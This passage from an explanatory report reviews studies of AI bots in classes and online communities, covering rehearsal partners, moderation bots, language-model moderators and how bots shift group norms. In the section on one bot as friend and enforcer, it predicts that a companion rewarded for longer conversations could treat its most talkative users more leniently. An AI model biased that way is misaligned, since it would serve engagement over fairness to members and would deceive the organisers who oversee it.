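Students made 0.73 voluntary contributions per session on average. After a second practice conversation of at least ten minutes, they made about 0.23 more in each later session, or 31% of the average. That is roughly one extra contribution every four or five sessions.

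The 31% is the additional effect of the second conversation. Students spoke less in the session after their first long conversation, and its estimated effect across all later sessions was slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero. Together, the two estimates come to about 0.17 extra contributions, or 23%. Many students also skipped the conversations or stopped before ten minutes. Among everyone assigned to a second round, whether or not they completed it, the gain was about 15%.

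Practising made no difference in the session the student had prepared for. If CAiSEY had mainly supplied arguments about the case, the benefit should have appeared that day. A delayed effect fits better with students becoming more comfortable speaking. They did report feeling more comfortable and learning more, though not being more focused or motivated. But greater comfort doesn't explain why students spoke less after the first conversation.

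CAiSEY took no part in the class itself, so every additional contribution was something a student said to other people. The experiment is not evidence that a companion that posts in the class chat would have the same effect.

The experiment also had no group that never used CAiSEY, and no group that rehearsed with a classmate instead. Wang and colleagues cite promising research on rehearsing with a classmate, which would also get two students talking to each other. They didn't record whether students who practised with CAiSEY prepared less with friends.

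If the whole class practised, participation might rise by less than 31%, because speaking time is limited. A section of about 75 students averages roughly 55 voluntary contributions per session, so the instructor would have to fit in another 17 if everyone spoke 31% more. Students who had practised were in the same room as students who hadn't, so some of the measured gain may have come from them taking turns that the other students would otherwise have had.

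### Discussing with ChatGPT instead of a classmate

*A Quasi-experimental Study of Conversational AI-supported Engagement in Large CS Courses* (Rani, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compares students' discussions with ChatGPT to their discussions with classmates. A software engineering class in the United States met online for two Friday activities. In the first, students read an article about React, a tool for building web pages, and discussed it with ChatGPT for ten minutes. A week later, they read about Angular, a similar tool, and discussed it with a randomly chosen classmate. The analysis covers 101 students who completed both activities.

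Students rated themselves as more engaged with ChatGPT than with a classmate, and they scored higher on the quiz afterwards (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.72). But everyone used ChatGPT first, and the articles and quizzes differed between the two weeks. React may have been easier or more familiar than Angular, or the students may have tired of the exercise by the second week. The study is only a quasi-experiment because neither the activities nor their order was randomly assigned.

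The chat logs suggest another reason for the higher scores. The researchers' prompt told ChatGPT to ask questions and explain whether the student's answers were right. It asked about three questions per conversation and gave feedback on nearly every answer. Two classmates together asked about the same number, so each had to answer only about half as many, and they gave feedback less than half the time. Their messages were short, and neither knew much about Angular.

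The study found a rise in engagement with the material. Rani and colleagues treat going off topic as a fault, and found three instances between classmates and one with ChatGPT. They suggest that classmates strayed because they had a social connection. Going off topic wastes time for a quiz on Angular, but in a class where students barely know each other, it might be how two of them become friends. The study didn't measure ties between students. A teacher who replaces peer discussion every week would want to know about those ties as well as engagement with the material.

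### Better exam results and fewer visits

In the largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), teachers designed their own bots. The researchers enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and randomly assigned whole classes to start using their teacher's bot at once or wait a term. Some teachers built coaches that asked questions and withheld answers, while others built simulated clients or bots that answered questions about deadlines. Most bots combined several functions.

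Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams in which students couldn't use AI. They compared each class's results with its results from earlier terms, then compared that change between the two groups. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when they analysed individual students and 0.26 when they analysed class averages. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to around the 60th percentile or slightly above. They dropped ten sets of class results because the exams hadn't reliably kept AI out. They added this rule after registering their plan, but it makes sense for a test of learning.

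Engagement, measured by attendance, finished homework or logins to the course website depending on the class, didn't detectably change in the trial. The estimated change was a fall of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.20, so a moderate drop is possible. A teacher who judged the bots only by these measures would have concluded that they did nothing, even though students learned more.

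None of those figures measures how much students talked to each other or to their teachers. The researchers interviewed all 25 teachers who had used AI, and six discussed students' use of human support. One reported fewer emails and fewer visits to office hours. Another said that the AI "reduces interaction between instructors and students" and wasn't sure whether that was good or bad. At least one other had seen no change in visits. Many of the missing emails may have been about deadlines, which students don't need to discuss with a professor. One student was glad not to attend office hours "for every single minuscule question".

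Few students in the survey complained about losing human contact. Of the 1,157 who said what they disliked or wanted improved, 3% asked to keep human support, while 23.5% wanted more AI in the course. One student found it "very weird" to study with AI instead of forming a study group. The survey probably understates the problem, because students may not notice a study group that never formed, and fewer than half of those invited responded.

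### Students who stop asking classmates

*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities, conducted between June and October 2024. Thirteen described AI coming between students who asked for help and those who gave it. One said that anyone who admits to struggling is now told to "just ChatGPT that instead". Another, who never used AI herself, asked friends for a push in the right direction, and they sent her code from ChatGPT. A student who gave help described pasting a classmate's question into ChatGPT, passing on the answer and being thanked warmly despite having done nothing.

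Several students also described quieter group spaces. One said that every class used to have a busy Discord server for questions about labs and homework. Her newer classes still had servers, but hardly anyone talked there because ChatGPT answered the questions. Another had stopped reading other people's questions on the class forum. Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their community, such as more isolation.

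Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal. They asked students directly whether AI had affected their relationships with classmates, which may have encouraged some to say yes, and 17 people are too few to show how common the change is. But the class chats in these accounts went quiet without a bot in them, so a teacher who decides against a class bot may still end up with a silent forum.

Records from a programming course at Virginia Tech fit the same story. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, give enrolment, forum posts and office-hour visits by semester, which work out as follows:

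| Semester | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | No figure |
| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | No figure |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Posts per student fell by more than half over two years, before the course officially allowed AI. After the course allowed it in autumn 2025, visits to office hours rose. Permission to use AI probably didn't cause the rise, because that semester the course also began letting students retake tests and let them review marked tests only with a teacher or teaching assistant. Some students may have found talking to the staff useful once they had a reason to go. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain both the fall and the partial recovery.

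The forum didn't recover in the same way, perhaps because nothing in the course required students to use it. A teacher who wants contact to continue may have to schedule it, regardless of the rules on AI.

### Choosing the bot's job

A teacher can use a bot as a rehearsal partner before class, as a helper that any student can ask, or as a participant in the discussion. The right choice depends on what the class lacks.

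If students know the material but won't speak, rehearsal has the best evidence behind it. The Columbia results suggest planning at least two rounds and continuing even if the class is quieter after the first. A teacher with enough time could have half the class rehearse with a classmate instead of the bot and compare how often each half speaks, a comparison the Columbia team didn't make.

If students get stuck in the evening and have nobody to ask, a helper makes more sense. The trial across 19 universities gives good reason to expect better exam results from a bot the teacher has designed around the course, but not from a generic one. However, students may stop taking questions to their classmates and the teacher. Two designs from the trial gave students a reason to interact anyway. In one, students wrote practice problems for the final exam, which their classmates used and rated. In the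 other, they used AI to write solutions with deliberate errors for classmates to find. A teacher could also set up the helper to pass some questions to the class forum, as a club might with Juno.

The case is weakest for a bot that joins the discussion as a participant. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) tested supportive and contrarian AI teammates in small student groups. Students sent a median of 10 messages in groups without AI, 12 with the supportive teammate and 11 with the contrarian one, differences small enough to be due to chance. The AI also did not make contributions more equal, but the groups were already well balanced, which left little room for improvement. In the Thanksgiving discussions that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, AI agents did not clearly increase replies between students.

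A companion like Juno is built to participate, so a teacher who adds one to the class chat starts with the role that has the least support. The same character could instead argue with each pupil the evening before a lesson and stay out of the chat while the class talks.

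## Giving the bot moderation work

A bot that stays out of the discussion can still help to run the group. Suppose that Priya, who joined the film club yesterday, gives away the ending of a film that half the members haven't seen. Juno could have told her about the club's spoiler rule when she arrived. It could also warn her now, delete her post or ban her. All of this counts as moderation, but the jobs affect people differently:

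| Job | Newcomers | Regular members | Volunteer moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Learn where to start, but may meet the bot before any person | May stop greeting people themselves | Have less routine work |
| Stating rules | Know what the group allows before they post | Scroll past a notice they already know | May have more posts to check, if more people join in |
| Warning | Get a chance to fix a mistake, but may feel judged | May find the bot condescending | Avoid some unpleasant conversations |
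| Removing | May leave after an honest mistake | See fewer bad posts, and lose some good ones | Spend less time on obvious cases and more on the bot's errors |
| Banning | Can't come back and do better | Are rid of a nuisance, or lose a friend | Have to deal with appeals |

Many of these entries are expectations. The evidence is best for stating rules and removing posts.

### Greeting newcomers

Online communities rely more on formal rules and penalties to teach newcomers how to behave than small offline groups do, according to *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026). This gives a few senior members a lot of influence over how newcomers settle in. If Juno greets everyone and explains the rules, it gets some of that influence.

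By mid-2008, three quarters of new Wikipedia users got their first message from a software tool, and it was often a warning. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) cites this figure, along with research in which standard welcome messages did less than personal ones to keep people contributing. A language model can easily write a different greeting for each newcomer, but a greeting from Juno doesn't show Priya that a member noticed her, as a personal one would.

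Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues (2013) piloted the Teahouse, a space on Wikipedia for supporting new editors. In their early findings, they stressed reaching newcomers soon after they arrive and giving them positive interactions. Juno could help by asking Priya for her favourite film and passing the answer to another member who likes that film.

### Posting the rules in r/science

The best evidence on stating rules comes from r/science, a Reddit community for discussing research, which had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment there with 2,190 discussions of journal articles. A simple bot posted a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The notice warned that the community's 1,200 moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice,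 according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The moderators hid the notices from themselves so that they wouldn't judge those discussions differently.

Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points, and newcomers also posted 70% more comments on average.

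Together, these effects gave the moderators more work. If newcomers write 100 comments without the notice, moderators keep about 53 and remove 47. With the notice, newcomers write 170, and moderators keep about 103 and remove 67. The community gets nearly twice as many acceptable comments from newcomers, but its volunteer moderators have about 40% more to remove. An early analysis by Matias (2016) measured removals of everyone's comments, including removals by Reddit's automatic filter, and found a similar rise of 36%.

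That analysis also covered 24 question-and-answer threads with scientists, where a notice reduced newcomers' comments by about 65%. Matias hadn't planned this comparison, and the sample was very small. The notice in those threads was also longer and invited students and academics to get a label showing their expertise, which may have made other people feel out of place. A host should at least keep the notice short.

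We can't tell from the experiment whether people behaved better or whether better-behaved people chose to comment. It also counted every kind of removed comment, so it doesn't show how much harassment fell. The r/science notice listed specific rules, which real moderators enforced. A vaguer appeal to behave well may have less effect. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people as they entered a simulated social media feed, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts.

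### Rejecting newcomers' edits on Wikipedia

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether newcomers had got worse or Wikipedia had become harder on them. With some Wikipedia volunteers, they read the first edits of newcomers from different years, without seeing the dates, and separated people trying to help from vandals.

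The share of newcomers who were trying to help had held fairly steady since 2006. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an early edit reverted (undone by someone else) rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Software tools made the loss of newcomers worse, according to Halfaker and colleagues. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers, including vandals, those who had an edit reverted in their first session had about half the odds of staying. If the person or bot that reverted the edit used a software tool, the odds roughly halved again, to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, the estimated effect of the tools was larger, but so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero.

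People made most of these tool-based rejections using programs such as Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits so that an editor can undo each one with a click. When newcomers wrote on an article's discussion page after a revert, editors who had used Huggle replied 7% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had used Twinkle, which adds buttons to the ordinary website. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had reverted them, but none of the major bots could reply.

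This evidence is observational, and Wikipedia was tightening its standards in the same years. Newcomers also became less likely to stay even after the analysis accounted for reverts. But many of the rejected newcomers seemed to have misunderstood the community's norms, and advance notice might have reduced those misunderstandings.

### Before the post or after it

Priya sees a notice before she has put any effort into a post, and it applies to everyone, whereas she learns from a removal that something she has already written isn't good enough. That difference probably explains some of the contrast between r/science and Wikipedia, but the two also differ in other ways. The r/science moderators used the notice in addition to removing comments, and they still removed about 40% of newcomers' comments in discussions that had it.

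The studies also measured different outcomes. Matias counted comments, while Halfaker and colleagues counted people who stayed. A newcomer who read the notice, posted one good comment and never came back would count as a success for Matias but a loss for Halfaker and colleagues. A host who tries a notice should check whether newcomers return as well as whether they post.

Removing comments can also improve behaviour without driving people away. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments scoring just above and just below the threshold at which Facebook's software intervenes, since these should otherwise be much alike. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. People whose comments Facebook deleted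 also commented less and broke fewer rules for a while, but the drop in commenting ended sooner. Hiding comments had little effect.

These results are compatible if most of the people on Facebook knew they were being rude, while many on Wikipedia thought they were helping. Priya may not know that the club has a spoiler rule, so if Juno deletes her post without explanation, she may conclude that the club doesn't want her. A member who posts spoilers every week to annoy people is a different case.

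### What members think of moderation bots

Regular members see moderation bots at work even when the bots leave their own posts alone. Smith, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Governance Bots on Sense of Virtual Community*, developed a questionnaire called GOV-BOTs to measure what Reddit users think of such bots. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the statements form two subscales:

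- Bot governance has four statements: that bots provide relevant resources, help to generate positive interactions, make the subreddit safer and help to remove inappropriate content.
- Bot tensions has three: that bots manipulate the subreddit for the worse, that they frequently upset users, and that it is startling when a bot responds to an issue instead of a human.

The survey also measured sense of virtual community, which is members' own judgement that their online space is a community. It used three statements: "We are a unit", "We are a community" and "We feel like a community to me".

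The study had 212 respondents in a pilot and 608 in the main survey. Main-survey respondents who rated bot governance more highly also had a stronger sense of community. The estimated link was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for how alike members seemed and 0.35 for how much they interacted.

Smith and colleagues expected bot tensions to weaken the sense of community, but the estimate was 0.05 and not distinguishable from zero. Among the 267 people who had noticed bots in their subreddit, it was 0.14, so those who saw more trouble from bots felt a slightly stronger sense of community. Smith and colleagues suggest that these people may have been protective of a place they cared about, or that trouble with a bot may have made the group's norms easier to see, but they didn't test either explanation.

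The positive link with bot governance doesn't mean that a better bot would make the film club feel more like a community. People rated the bots and the community in the same survey, so someone who loves a subreddit may have rated everything about it generously. Good moderators could also explain the link, if they both set up useful bots and bring people together. Smith and colleagues assumed, based on theory, that opinions of bots affect the sense of community, but the same answers could come from the reverse effect. They acknowledge that their methods can't settle the causes.

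A host faces two further problems. More than half of the main respondents hadn't noticed any bots or weren't sure, so they were judging something they had barely seen. The questionnaire also told people to ignore chatbots. A host can replace "bots" with "Juno" in the statements, and Smith and colleagues encourage such adaptations, but somebody would have to check that the new version still measures the same thing. The three community statements don't mention bots, so a host can use them more or less as they are.

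### What volunteers do once a bot helps

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, a study of 156 subreddits, found that volunteer moderators did 20.9% more policing after bots arrived, especially of subjective rules. In larger communities they also gave more explanations and suggestions, and volunteers generally stayed in the role for longer. Bots may have dealt with the obvious cases and left people more time for the ones that need judgement. However, communities might also adopt bots just as they become harder to moderate, which could explain some of the increase, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this.

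More moderation doesn't necessarily lead to more friendly contact with members. Smith and colleagues cite research in which moderators had fewer casual conversations with members, and more about moderation, after adopting AutoModerator, Reddit's standard rule-based bot. Similarly, Safadi and colleagues found that key members' connections fell as supervisory bots became more active. If the film club's organiser spends the time saved on more enforcement, members may come to know the organiser mainly as the person who deletes things.

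Bots also don't seem to save enough work to keep up with a community's growth. Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, compared 107,006 subreddits. By their estimates, a subreddit with ten times as many active users has about 13 to 15 times as many removed comments but only about nine times as many comments from bots. They measured bot activity only by bots' public comments, so their count of human enforcement may include posts that a bot silently removed. In a club of forty, the organiser can probably read every post, and a removal bot would save very little work.

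Volunteers also care about who makes the final decision. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of Facebook group moderators who cared more about keeping that control than about a tool's accuracy. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from earlier research and presents a tool that helps moderators find good posts to reward but leaves the choice to them. Juno could do something similar by privately suggesting posts for the organiser to highlight.

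### Where harassment goes after a ban

A ban can move harassment to other communities. Nguyen, Rai and Maruping (2024), in *Understanding the Unintended Effects of Human-Machine Moderation in Addressing Harassment*, studied Reddit communities that used a block-list bot to keep out sources of harassment. They analysed 4 million comments and used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the bot. Membership of the communities with the bot fell over time, and harassment increased in neighbouring communities on the same topic.

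The method can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Even so, a host who counts only the abuse in their own group could think harassment has stopped when it has moved elsewhere. If the film club bans someone who then joins another film club in the same town, the total abuse may not change. The club may still be right to ban them, since its members shouldn't have to put up with abuse to protect another group. But a bot that bans automatically from a list can also exclude people who would have behaved well, before anyone in the club has spoken to them.

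### Language models as moderators

Much of this evidence concerns bots that follow fixed rules, which can make crude mistakes. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reports this and similar errors among 4.3 million log entries from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits.

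About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or bot, made conflicting decisions. In disputed cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the person had usually restored something the bot removed. But at most about 14% of bots' actions were in disputed cases, so this doesn't show that bots were usually wrong. Some of the unchallenged removals may still have been mistakes that no one checked.

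A language model wouldn't flag "entrenched" as a banned topic, but its decisions may not match what a particular group tolerates. Alipour and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini and a Gemini Flash model, a subreddit's description, its rules and one comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1, the best model scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on cases where human moderators had disagreed.

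These scores are low partly because the test was hard. The models saw the comment without the conversation around it, and when moderators disagree there may be no right answer. Stronger models are now available, and one that can read the whole thread should do better. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also found only moderate accuracy, and the models it tested had particular trouble with rules specific to one community. A host can test a current model on the group's past moderation decisions before letting it remove anything.

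Warnings might suit a language model better, because it can stay patient with people who exhaust volunteers. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in seven subreddits between August 2023 and April 2024, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They invited people to talk privately with a chatbot after moderators or filters had removed their toxic comments. Of the 893 who agreed, a randomly chosen group got a conversation and the rest did not.

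Many of the conversations went well, and some people expressed regret or thanked the bot for its advice. But over four weeks, people who had the conversation were no less toxic than those who didn't, and no more or less active. People with a history of toxic comments were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the conversations that went well may have been with people who had less need of moderation.

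The bot's opening questions seemed to affect how people responded. When it asked people why they had written the removed comment, 29% of conversations included hostility and 12% included some reflection. When a second version asked more general questions about online behaviour, 11% included hostility and 34% some reflection. However, the two versions ran at different times with different invitations. Only 9% of people accepted the second version's gentler invitation, compared with 20% for the first, so it may have attracted calmer people. People often complained that the bot was condescending, especially in the first version.

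The r/science result is the easiest to apply to a language-model bot, since people wrote the notice and the bot only had to post it. Juno can do the same if it posts the club's wording unchanged. The Wikipedia result applies in part. A removal would probably still discourage a well-meaning newcomer, but Juno could explain the rule when she asks, which Wikipedia's bots couldn't. Foote and colleagues tested conversations with people who had been abusive, so their disappointing result may not apply to someone like Priya.

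The increase in volunteers' work is less likely to carry over, because rule-based bots left subjective decisions to people, whereas a vendor may offer a language model to make them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a community could then lose the expertise its moderators gain by applying the rules, and might start rewriting the rules to suit the model. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it is plausible, because an organiser who never has to decide whether a post is a spoiler may not notice that the spoiler rule is badly written.

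### One bot as friend and enforcer

Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, analysed 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned moderators. Opinions of moderators improved most when communities added moderators who were active members before and during their time in the role. Stricter enforcement went with worse opinions in most kinds of community, although news communities were an exception. Removing an extra 3 percentage points of content went with a 9-point rise in the share of posts and comments about moderators that were negative.

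This might mean that Juno, which talks to everyone, would make a well-liked moderator. It might also recognise a running joke that an ordinary filter would delete. But unlike an active human member, Juno doesn't have to live with the rules or with the other members' opinion of it.

People also tell a companion things they normally wouldn't tell a moderator. Suppose Mara tells Juno that she can't stand Tomas. If Juno can issue warnings, Mara has to wonder whether it will treat her next disagreement with him as harassment. Either she stops confiding in Juno, or she continues and feels betrayed when it warns her. A human moderator who had heard the same thing could let another moderator decide.

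The vendor's incentives make this worse. If the vendor trains Juno to keep people talking, Juno may be more lenient with Mara, who talks to it the most, and less patient with members who ignore it. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a reward for longer conversations could favour lenient replies just as it can favour clingy goodbyes. This is a prediction, since the studies above didn't test a companion that also punishes. A host would find such a bias hard to detect in a small group.

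The film club can avoid the problem by dividing the work. Juno can introduce newcomers to members, post the rules and answer questions about them. If the club gets spam, a filter with no name or personality can hold suspicious posts until a moderator looks at them. People still handle warnings, removals and bans. When Priya posts her spoiler, the organiser can hide the ending, explain the rule and ask what she thought of the rest of the film.

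## Watching for changes in the group's norms

Even if Juno never warns anyone or deletes a post, it may change how members treat each other. A norm is a shared expectation about how members behave, upheld by approval and disapproval. In the film club, members might expect one another to argue bluntly, thank whoever recommends a good film and point out mistakes. Unlike posted rules, these habits are unwritten, so the organiser may not notice when they fade.

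### Four ways a bot can change a norm

Members may copy the bot's tone. If Juno praises every opinion before answering it, members may start doing the same. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this kind of copying in about 35,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, using a simple formula:

copying = P(reply has a feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

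If 20% of members' replies to Juno contain an exclamation mark, but 35% do when Juno has just used one, the score is the difference, 0.15. English speakers copied ChatGPT's use of small words, such as pronouns and articles, about as much as people copied each other. They scored 0.035 with ChatGPT, while people in two older collections of human conversations scored between 0.020 and 0.036.

In Blevins's study of private chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ChatGPT copied its users about twice as much as they copied it on the same words, and more than three times as much on nouns. If Juno and the members sound alike after a few months, Juno may have done most of the adapting. The study didn't test whether people carried the borrowed style into conversations with anyone else.

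A bot also rewards some posts with attention. If Juno reacts to jokes and ignores long reviews, members have a reason to write more jokes. A bot can also show disapproval. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026), bots replied to insults on Reddit. Replies that used a meme or avoided the conflict scored about 1.4 points higher in readers' votes than replies that confronted the person. People interviewed for *Echoes of Norms* (2026) said that a bot that answered hateful comments had calmed arguments and informed bystanders. Votes and interviews show what readers liked, which may differ from what they later did.

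The bot can make a behaviour look common. If Juno rates every film out of ten and writes a third of the messages, someone who joined last week may assume the club always rates films.

Finally, members may have fewer chances to help or correct one another. If Juno fixes every wrong release date within seconds, Tomas never needs to, and after a while a correction from a person may seem rude. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* reports an experiment with teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot verbally supported the outsider, the outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer backchannels, the small responses such as "right" or "mm-hm" that show someone is listening.

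### A robot that admitted its mistakes

A different robot got people to respond to each other more. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) put 153 people into 51 groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot. The groups played 30 rounds of a railway-building game on tablets, in which the whole group failed if any player did. The researchers arranged for each player, including the robot, to fail twice.

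In some groups the robot ended each round with a vulnerable remark, such as "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round", a personal story or a bad joke. In others it gave a neutral fact about the game, or said nothing.

| The robot's remarks | Average talking time per person | Total talk to other people | Total talk to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 254 seconds | 178 minutes | 24 minutes |
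| Neutral | 124 seconds | 83 minutes | 10 minutes |
| None | 120 seconds | 83 minutes | 6 minutes |

People with the vulnerable robot talked roughly twice as much as people with the neutral robot, and they spent 95 of the 109 extra minutes talking to other people. Their responses to each other also increased more over the game than in the neutral groups. The vulnerable and neutral remarks were about the same length, so the difference came from what the robot said rather than how much it said.

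Talking time was more equal with either speaking robot than with the silent one. People with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but no more supportive.

The robot mixed admissions, stories and jokes, so a host can't tell from this study which kind of remark mattered. Some of the stories were false, including one about its undefeated soccer team. Juno could honestly admit that it got a director's name wrong and thank the member who noticed, but that might work less well than the full mixture. Most participants barely knew each other and spent only one session together. Members of an established club may not need a robot to make them comfortable.

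### Slightly random bots

A bot's behaviour can also affect people who have no contact with it. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game. In each session, a network of 20 players had five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. Players could see only their neighbours' choices.

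Groups often got stuck because each player had made the best local choice while a clash remained somewhere. In most sessions, three simple bots replaced three of the people. The bots usually picked the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some versions picked at random 10% or 30% of the time.

When the bots acted randomly 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots. The median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made groups clearly faster than those without bots.

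The bots changed how people played with one another. Bots with no randomness made people more predictable too, which left some of them stuck for longer. With the 10% bots, clashes that nobody could fix locally became rarer even between people who weren't connected to a bot. In another experiment, 340 people who knew about the bots got similar results.

The colouring game had right answers, but a film club has no puzzle that Juno could solve by acting oddly one time in ten. The more randomly the bots in the game acted, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours. A host should conclude that members' habits can change even if they never talk to the bot, and so watch those members too.

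### How many it takes to change a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority has to be to change what everyone else does. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for the face and lost money if they didn't.

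Once a whole group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always typed a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with more.

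Centola and colleagues stress that 25% isn't a universal figure. It might not apply to a club, where people may care about their habits and nobody pays them to match each other.

Language models have played the same kind of game without any people. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024 preprint, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used populations of 24 or 48 copies of one model. The minority needed to change a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population already used. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models changed convention with a minority of 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two never changed. A host can't use these figures to predict what people will do.

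It is also unclear what percentage of the group Juno represents. Juno is one of 41 participants, or about 2%, but it wrote 16 of the 31 messages that Thursday evening, or 52%. In Centola's game everybody had about the same number of turns, so both counts gave the same answer. A bot that talks to everyone could have more influence than one quiet member, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

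Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people and language-model agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. The researchers measured how alike the whole group's descriptions were at the end:

| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
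|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 0.725, about 4% higher |

With three agents in the group, people mostly kept their own way of describing the shape, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When there were 18 agents, the group settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people used the final description even though they agreed with it less. A host who measured only how closely members' descriptions matched would have rated the two groups about equally. In the Thanksgiving discussions, AI agents instead made students' posts more varied, perhaps because students weren't rewarded for matching.

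People were less willing to adopt a description when they thought their partner was an AI, except in the group with 18 agents, which had only six people. Clearly labeling the AI may therefore help members keep their own habits.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Chen and colleagues appear to have run one group at each proportion. When they used a weaker model for a third of the group, similarity rose from 0.534 to 0.725, so the result at 33.3% may depend as much on the model as on the number of agents.

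### Experiments where bots changed little

Attention from a bot doesn't always get people to post more. A Reddit experiment summarised in *Assessing Peer Award Diversification on Reddit* (2023) found that people who received awards from other users went on to write longer and more frequent posts, which resembled the ones that had won awards. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment between April 2025 and January 2026, reported in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, and got a different result.

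In one experiment, relatively inexperienced users received awards worth $1 from an account that looked human or one identified as a bot. The accompanying message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that received no award, there were nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

No award significantly raised the number or total length of recipients' contributions over the next 12 hours. People who received a lottery award from a bot wrote less than the control group, and their posts were less positive. Recipients also sent more private replies to the human account than to the bot.

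The fall after bot lottery awards could be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results. Even if they had corrected only for the eight comparisons between kinds of award and the control group, the clearest fall (p = 0.009) would have missed the corrected threshold of about 0.006. Reddit had also changed its award system since the earlier experiment, so awards may mean less now. Juno's daily reactions in a small club could matter more than one award from a stranger.

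*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found that a bot's strategy had little effect on how much its three human groupmates contributed. For ten rounds, each player decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. The 236 participants weren't noticeably more generous with a bot that always gave everything, and it made no detectable difference whether the software labelled the bot as human or AI.

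Participants in that game saw only the group's total. When people know which player is a bot, they can treat it differently. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) arranged two people and two bots in a ring. On each turn, a player saw how much the next player had given to somebody else, then decided how many of ten tokens to give that player. Some participants knew which players were bots, while others believed everyone was human.

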